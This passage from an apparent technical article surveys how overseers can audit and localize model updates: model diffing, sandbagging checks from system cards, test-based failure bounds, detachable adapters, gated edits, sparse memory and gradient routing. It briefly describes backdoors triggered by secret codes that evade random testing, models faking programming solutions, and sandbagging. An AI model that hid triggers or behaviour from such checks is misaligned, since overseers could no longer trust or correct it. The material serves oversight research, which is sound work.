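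In other cases, the investigator had good evidence but did not use it. For the model that faked solutions to programming problems, one tool showed features about the input and output formats of programming contests. The investigator asked general questions about puzzles and code but never tested for faked solutions.

### A side effect in the test models

Sheshadri and colleagues also found an accidental change in their own models. They had another model scan 11,060 transcripts of the investigations for odd behaviour unrelated to the hidden behaviour. In about a fifth of the transcripts, the model under investigation finished its answer and then made up the user's next message. Nearly all of these transcripts came from models trained with penalties for confessing.

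The cause was a mistake in the training data. On average, 11.2% of the examples contained a user's message where the assistant's answer should have been. The researchers corrected the data and retrained the models. In the most affected model, the rate on a targeted test fell from 66.3% to 0.6%, and the remaining cases were false alarms.

They then compared the outputs and internal states of three of the retrained models with those of the original. They found no more invented messages, but they found other damage. The models sometimes made up facts, went off topic or used inappropriate words. This check is closer to the overseer's task than the main experiment, because the researchers had both versions and did not know what they would find. They acknowledge that such a limited check can't rule out subtler changes.

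### What a clean set of tests rules out

Suppose the overseer runs the model with the contractor's adapter on 3,000 randomly chosen customer questions and finds no failures. If the true failure rate is p and the tests are independent, the probability of this result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰. Setting that to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/3000) ≈ 0.001

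The failure rate is therefore probably below about 0.1%. A company that answers 100,000 questions a day could still have up to about 100 failures daily. When a large number of tests produces no failures, this upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of tests, so lowering it to one in a million would take about three million tests without a failure.

The calculation also assumes that the overseer recognizes every failure. If a reviewer notices only half of them, the limit doubles to about 0.2%.

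The limit applies only to questions drawn from the same distribution as the test questions. If none of the 3,000 test questions contained a secret code, the adapter could fail every time someone used the code and still pass all the tests.

Model diffing can help the overseer choose better questions. If "refund" is among the tokens whose scores rose most, they can ask about refunds in many different ways. Because these questions are not a random sample, they don't lower the limit, but they may expose a failure that thousands of random questions would miss.

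### Model diffing in system cards

Developers have used some of these comparisons on their own models. A system card is a developer's report on a new model's abilities and safety test results. According to Jiralerspong and Bricken, Anthropic used model diffing in the system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, to track how behaviours linked to the model's awareness of being tested emerged during training.

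*Diff Mining* also cites that card's section on logit diff amplification, which exaggerates the difference between two models' output scores while the new model writes, so that rare new behaviours appear more often. If the exaggeration is too strong, the text stops making sense, and some changes may be too weak to show up before that happens.

The February 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6 describes experiments with several tools for studying internal states, including sparse autoencoder features, and also compares the behaviour of different versions of the model. According to a passage quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6*, Anthropic took 1,000 transcripts of dangerous-capability tests from the final version, two partly trained versions, and a version trained only to be helpful. Another model graded the transcripts for signs of sandbagging, and a researcher reviewed the suspicious ones.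 They found no explicit sandbagging by Opus 4.6. If a quarter of the transcripts came from the final version, the calculation above would put its rate of detectable sandbagging below about 1.2% on tests of this kind.

In the card for Claude Opus 5, from July 2026, Anthropic compares the model's answers with those of Opus 4.8. Opus 5 gave fewer failed or borderline answers in long conversations about elections. On some harm-reduction topics, such as how to do something risky more safely, its answers tended to be longer and more detailed than Anthropic wanted.

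## What does localization still give an overseer?

An overseer can use a change's location without knowing what the change does. If a company keeps an update separate from the rest of the model, the overseer can switch it off, remove it and check that nothing else has changed. Some designs also let the overseer prove that an update has no effect on a given input. These benefits all depend on conditions that are easy to overlook.

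### Switching an update off

Suppose the company's model promises a customer a refund that the rules don't allow. The contractor's adapter for shorter answers may be responsible, or the old model might have made the same promise. As long as the adapter is kept separate, the overseer can rerun the customer's message with and without it. If everything else stays the same, the adapter must have caused any difference between the answers.

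"Everything else" includes the company's standing instructions to the model, any documents it retrieves, any other adapters, and chance. A language model usually picks each token at random according to the probabilities it calculates, so the same model can answer the same message differently. An engineer can remove this variation by making both runs use the same sequence of random numbers. Rounding errors can still vary with how busy the hardware is, so the overseer should first check that the old model gives the same answer twice.

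The test shows that the adapter made a difference, but not how large it was. Suppose the old model gives the word "refund" a probability of 0.30 at some point in the answer, the adapter raises this to 0.32, and the software writes the word whenever its random number is below the probability. If the random number is 0.31, only the model with the adapter writes "refund". The adapter caused the word to appear in that run, but over many runs the old model would write it almost as often. To measure the effect, the overseer has to compare the probabilities or repeat the test with many random sequences.

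The test also needs a message to start from, so an overseer can use it to settle a complaint about a known answer but not to find answers that nobody has complained about.

### Removing an update

Detaching a separate adapter restores the old model exactly, but subtracting a merged one may not. In a 16-bit format, adding BA to a weight and then subtracting it can leave the weight one rounding step away from its original value, so it is safer to keep a copy of the old weights.

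Later training is a bigger obstacle, because any later update was trained with the adapter in place, and removing the adapter leaves a combination no one has tested. To keep the later update without the adapter, the company would have to restore the weights from before the adapter and repeat the later training. For a model that keeps learning after deployment, this could mean saving the weights and the training data at every step. Removing the third of ten updates would mean repeating the seven that came after it.

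Removal also doesn't undo what the model has already done. Customers still have the promises it made, and if it could issue refunds itself, that money has been paid out. Its answers may also have been used to train another model. Askin and colleagues passed misalignment from one model to another in this way, and repairing the first model would not have repaired the second.

### Keeping a record

A company can check that it is still running the update it approved by recording a hash of each file at approval and comparing it with the current hash. With a function such as SHA-256, two different files practically never produce the same hash, so if the base model's hash still matches, every weight is the same. If it doesn't match, a diff against the saved copy shows which weights changed.

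The guarantee covers only what the company hashes. The model's answers also depend on the system prompt, the tokenizer, and the sampling settings. A matching hash for an adapter on disk doesn't show that the server loaded it, or that the server loaded nothing else. The record therefore has to cover everything in the running system.

A matching hash shows that an adapter is the same file the overseer approved, but it doesn't show what the adapter does. If the approved file had a backdoor, the matching file has it too.

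### Gates that keep an update inactive

An ordinary adapter adds at least a little to a layer's output for almost any message. A gated update multiplies its contribution by a number g(x) that depends on the input:

new output = old output + g(x) · contribution

When g(x) is exactly zero, the output is the same as before the update, whatever the contribution would have been. The overseer can therefore prove that the update did not change the output for that input without understanding the update.

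The simplest gate chooses between two models. *Memory-Based Model Editing at Scale* (Mitchell, Lin and colleagues, 2022) presented SERAC, which leaves the base model unchanged and stores each edit as text, such as "Who is the UK PM? Boris Johnson". For each question, a small classifier estimates the probability that each stored edit applies. If the highest estimate is below 0.5, the base model answers as before. Otherwise, a separate override model answers, using the question and the most relevant edit.

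This gives the overseer a check that takes little compute. They can run a month of customers' questions through the classifier alone and list those that would go to the override model. The answers to all the others are certain to be the same as before, so the overseer only needs to review the answers to the listed questions.

The guarantee applies only to inputs for which the gate is closed, and the gate can make mistakes. Mitchell and colleagues tested SERAC on factual questions with ten edits at a time. Some questions were hard because they resembled an edit but fell outside its scope, and others because it took some reasoning to see that they fell within it. For example, if the edit concerned the class of the ship USS Lawrence, a hard question outside its scope was about the class of USS Sumner.

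| Question | Gate correct | Override model correct |
|---|---|---|
| Edit applies, easy | 98.5% | 99.6% |
| Edit applies, hard | 85.5% | 98.7% |
| Edit does not apply, easy | 99.6% | 12.3% |
| Edit does not apply, hard | 96.7% | 4.2% |

If the gate wrongly stays closed, the old answer remains in place, so the edit fails but does no new damage. If the gate wrongly opens, the question goes to the override model, which will very probably get it wrong. At the error rate for easy questions, a company that receives 100,000 unrelated questions a day would send 400 of them to the override model, which would answer about 350 incorrectly.

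Gates also do worse on some subjects than others. On a fact-checking task, the classifier correctly classified only 70.6% of the hard cases outside an edit's scope. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that numbers are part of the problem, since a sentence about 105,000 coronavirus deaths looks very similar to one about 111,000.

The overseer also cannot list every input that would open a gate. A backdoor is a kind of gated update, with its trigger as the gate. If a contractor supplied a gate that opened only for a secret code, every ordinary question would pass the check, and the proof would be correct for each one.

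### Gates inside the model

Other methods put the gate inside the network. In *Aging with GRACE*, Hartvigsen, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues (2022) attached a list of edits to one layer of a model. Each entry has a replacement for the layer's output, a radius, and a key, which is the internal state that the edited input produced. If a new input's state falls within the radius of the nearest key, the model uses the replacement. Otherwise the layer runs as usual.

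After 1,000 GRACE edits in a row, a small question-answering model's score on its original test questions fell from 0.72 to 0.69, compared with 0.56 after ordinary fine-tuning on the same corrections. GRACE changes no weights, so the loss must have come from questions that fell inside some entry's radius. A larger radius helps an edit cover rewordings but also catches more unrelated questions.

A small radius also makes an edit less likely to apply when a question is reworded. When Li and colleagues tested GRACE on the larger Llama-2-7B, it left unrelated answers almost untouched, but its edits carried over to only 0.3% to 8.6% of rewordings. Such edits also don't extend to the facts they imply. In an example from Hartvigsen and colleagues, correcting a model's answer about the latest pandemic in the United States does not correct its answer about the one before.

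Detaching GRACE's whole list of edits restores the original model exactly. *Aging with GRACE* presents this as an advantage over methods that write edits into the weights, where edits are hard to trace. Undoing a single edit is less simple. When a new edit is close to an old one that gives the same answer, GRACE enlarges the old entry's radius instead of adding an entry, so 1,000 edits shared 137 entries. When the answers conflict, it adds an entry and shrinks its neighbour's radius. Deleting the new entry later would leave the neighbour's radius reduced unless someone had recorded the old value.

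The proof also requires gates to close completely, but the usual S-shaped function approaches zero without reaching it. With 839 edits in one layer, as in Li and colleagues' ALOE, gates each open by 0.001 would add up to 0.84 of a full edit. ALOE therefore subtracts 0.001 from every gate and sets negative results to zero. On prompts that the edits should not have affected, the median change in the model's final internal state was zero, but the average was 11.5%, so on some prompts a gate had opened and changed the state a lot.

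In a transformer, the gate has to stay closed at every token. If it opens at one, attention can carry the change to all later tokens, even if the gate is closed there.

### Sparse memory

A memory layer works as many small gates. *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues, 2025) uses a 1.3-billion-parameter model in which a pool of a million memory slots replaces one MLP block. Each slot has a key and a value. At every token, each of the layer's four heads finds the 32 slots whose keys best match the current internal state and blends their values. The other slots contribute nothing.

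To teach the model something new, the researchers change the values of a few slots and freeze everything else. They look for slots that the new text uses heavily and other texts rarely use. For slot i, the score is:

score = (share of the new text's reads that go to slot i) × log[(B + 1) / (bᵢ + 1)]

Here B is the number of background batches of ordinary text, 1,000 in the main experiments, and bᵢ is the number of those batches that read slot i. A slot that gets 1% of the reads and appears in 9 background batches scores 0.046. A slot that gets 2% of the reads but appears in 999 background batches scores only 0.00002, so training doesn't change it. That slot probably has a general function, such as handling grammar.

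Training changes only values, and only in one layer, so the model reads the same slots for a given text before and after the update. If none of those slots has changed, the model's output for that text is provably the same. An overseer could check this by comparing those slots with the list of changed slots.

The proof may apply to few texts. A ten-token message triggers 1,280 reads. If 1% of the slots had changed and the reads were random, the chance of missing every changed slot would be about three in a million. Real reads are far from random, and Lin and colleagues chose which slots to change so as to avoid commonly read ones. But they did not report how many texts avoided all the changed slots.

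They measured forgetting instead. After the model had learned 1,000 facts one at a time, its score on a separate set of questions, NaturalQuestions, had fallen by 11% with the sparse method, 71% with LoRA and 89% when training could change every weight. The sparse method used a different training algorithm, chosen because it worked best with that method, but it also caused less forgetting when all three used the same one. *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) reports similarly little forgetting after adding memory layers to already trained models, though the balance between learning and forgetting depended on the task and on how the slots were scored.

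The 11% is much better than the alternatives, but it is not zero, and it is an average over one set of questions. Sparse memory makes side effects less likely, but an overseer can only confirm that a given text is unaffected by checking that text.

### Training a capability into a removable part

Developers can also decide in advance which part of a model will learn a particular subject, so that they can later delete that part. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) did this in *Gradient Routing* by controlling which weights each piece of training text could change.

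In ordinary training, every text can change every weight. Gradient routing adds a mask. In its simplest form, the change to weight i after a text x is:

change in θᵢ = −η · mᵢ(x) · gᵢ(x)

Here gᵢ(x) is the gradient of the model's prediction error, η is the size of the training step, and the mask mᵢ(x) is 1 or 0. For a text about viruses, the mask is 1 in a reserved part of the network and 0 elsewhere, so only the reserved part learns from that text. After training, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero.

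If developers can label all the texts about viruses, they can leave those texts out of the training data. Routing is more useful when the labels are incomplete. Once the reserved part has begun to specialize in viruses, it also helps predict unlabelled texts about viruses. That leaves less error for the rest of the network to learn from, so more of the new knowledge collects in the reserved part. Cloud and colleagues call this absorption. When they routed the word "California" to a single entry of the residual stream, that entry also became associated with Oregon, Texas and Sacramento, which they had not routed.

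They tried this on a model with 0.7 billion parameters, routing 20 words related to virology to 80 neurons in each of eight layers. Deleting those neurons damaged the model's predictions of ordinary text more than those of text related to biological weapons. The researchers repaired the model with a little training on ordinary text, then tried to restore its knowledge of virology by training on two examples. Afterwards, perplexity on the weapons-related text was still about 20% higher than before the deletion, and perplexity on ordinary text was about 3% higher.

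In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) refined the method and removed biology from a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia. They reserved one attention head and 64 neurons in each layer. Texts labelled as biology changed only those weights. They switched the reserved weights off during training on some of the other texts, so that the rest of the model learned to work without them.

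To test the removal, they retrained the model on biology until it predicted biology as well as a model that had never lost it. This took 350 steps, or 92 million tokens of biology text. A model trained without articles on biology, medicine, chemistry or the environment also took 350 steps. A model treated with RMU, which suppresses knowledge after training, took only 50. The removal they tested also made the model slightly worse on other subjects, equivalent to losing about 5% of the training computation.

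In a separate experiment, Shilov and colleagues measured how much knowledge leaks outside the reserved part when labels are missing. They trained a small model on English and Spanish stories, left 20% of the Spanish text (144 million tokens) unlabelled, and then removed Spanish from the model. Afterwards it was as good at Spanish as an ordinary model would be after training on 965,000 Spanish tokens, about 0.7% of the unlabelled amount. The leak shrank as model size increased from 8 million to 64 million parameters, though even the largest is tiny by current standards.

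### Several removable modules

A developer may want to give one customer access to a model's knowledge of virology and another access to its knowledge of cybersecurity. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) added a small MLP block, or module, to each layer for each of four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. Text about a subject always trained that subject's module, but trained the shared weights only half the time. Switching off a subject's modules removes the model's knowledge of that subject.

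Each model's score is the fraction of an ordinary training run needed to predict a subject equally well, so a score of 1 means the model matches the fully trained ordinary model. In a test with children's stories, a model with one category removed scored 0.61 on that category, while a model that had never seen it scored 0.65. Even perfect removal would leave a fairly high score, because a model can learn most of what it needs to predict that category from the other stories.

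On the four technical subjects, the method performed nearly as well as training a separate model for each customer on filtered data, at about a fifth of the cost. This held for models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. When half the training data had no labels, removed subjects scored 0.60 with this method and 0.85 with filtering. Far more of the unlabelled knowledge had therefore ended up in the removable modules.

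With complete labels, ordinary adapters did about as well. Roland and colleagues trained a base model without the four subjects, froze it, and taught each subject to a separate adapter. Detaching an adapter then removes its subject, because the base model never learned it. By contrast, if the contractor's adapter made the model more willing to promise refunds, detaching it would return the model to its earlier behavior, which may already have included some improper promises.

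Cloud and colleagues also routed behaviour rather than knowledge, in a toy world where a program moves around a 25-square grid. They could tell in only some rounds whether it had reached the square they wanted or one they didn't. Using those rounds, they trained one module to seek the wanted square and another to seek the unwanted ones, then used only the first. With labels for 5% of the squares, this worked about as well as other methods with six times as many labels. The method depends on the program still acting sensibly with a module missing, which more complicated systems may not do.

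None of these experiments shows that a dangerous capability is gone from a leading model. The studies of language models measured how well the models predicted text, not whether they could help someone make a weapon. A user could put the missing information into a prompt. Some harmful knowledge overlaps with useful knowledge, and it may be impossible to separate the two. Roland and colleagues don't know whether the separation would survive later training, such as training to follow instructions. A model that keeps learning could also relearn the subject in its shared weights, so switching off the original module would no longer remove it.

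### Approved updates can fail together

Suppose a network's output is ReLU(x + d₁ + d₂ − 1), where d₁ and d₂ are zero until an engineer applies an update to them. One update sets d₁ to 0.6, and another sets d₂ to 0.6. For the input x = 0, the results are:

| Updates applied | Calculation | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | ReLU(−1) | 0 |
| Only d₁ | ReLU(−0.4) | 0 |
| Only d₂ | ReLU(−0.4) | 0 |
| Both | ReLU(0.2) | 0.2 |

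An overseer who tested each update separately on this input would correctly find that neither changes the output, but the two together do. The same is true for every x above −0.2 and up to 0.4, so more tests of the separate updates in that range would not reveal their combined effect.

Attribution is also harder when updates act in combination. With both updates applied, switching off either one brings the output from 0.2 back to 0, so each seems responsible for the whole effect, although neither has any effect alone. The switch-off test is still correct, but its result holds only when the same other updates are active.

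The number of combinations grows quickly with the number of updates. Ten updates can form 1,013 combinations of two or more, including 45 pairs. An overseer can't test them all, but can test the one the company intends to run, and test again whenever the company adds or removes an update.

Roland and colleagues saw interference when they combined adapters. Each of the four worked well alone, but when they added all four to the base model together, performance fell on every subject. Their modules did not have this problem, even though they had never trained the model with all the modules active at once, and they don't yet know why.

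Gates can limit interference between edits. SERAC uses a classifier to pick the most relevant edit for each question and applies only that one, so the effects of two edits never combine. It performed nearly as well with 75 edits as with one, while MEND, which changes the weights, came close to failing completely. A new edit can still take over a question that an older edit used to handle, but it has no effect on questions where the classifier ranks another edit higher.

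With gates in several layers, the overseer has to check them while all the updates are attached, because an open gate in an early layer changes the internal state that later gates receive and could open one that would otherwise have stayed closed. If this check finds every gate closed for an input, the output is the same as the base model's, however many updates there are. If exactly one gate is open, the output is the same as with that update alone, so testing that update alone on that input is enough. Only inputs that open two or more gates need a test of the combination.

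### Questions to ask about an update

| The overseer's question | What localization answers | What further evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Did this update cause this answer? | Yes or no, if the update is detachable and everything else stays fixed | Repeated runs to measure how often, with the same other updates active |
| Can we get the old model back? | Yes, if the old weights are intact; later updates may need retraining | A list of actions taken and of where the model's outputs went |
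| Is this the only change? | Yes, if the hashes of all other files match | Proof of what the running system loaded, including instructions and settings |
| Does it affect this input? | No, if its gate is exactly zero at every token | For an open gate or an ungated update, a run with and without it |
| Which other inputs does it affect? | With a gate, a list for any set of inputs the overseer already has | Tests on new and unusual inputs, and a search for triggers |
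| Has the capability gone? | The removable part no longer contributes | Attempts to bring it back by prompting and retraining, and tests on real tasks |
| Is it safe alongside other updates? | Separate tests are enough for inputs that open at most one gate | Tests of the exact combination in use, repeated after every change |
| Is the new behaviour acceptable? | Nothing | Tests of the behaviour and a decision about what the company will allow |
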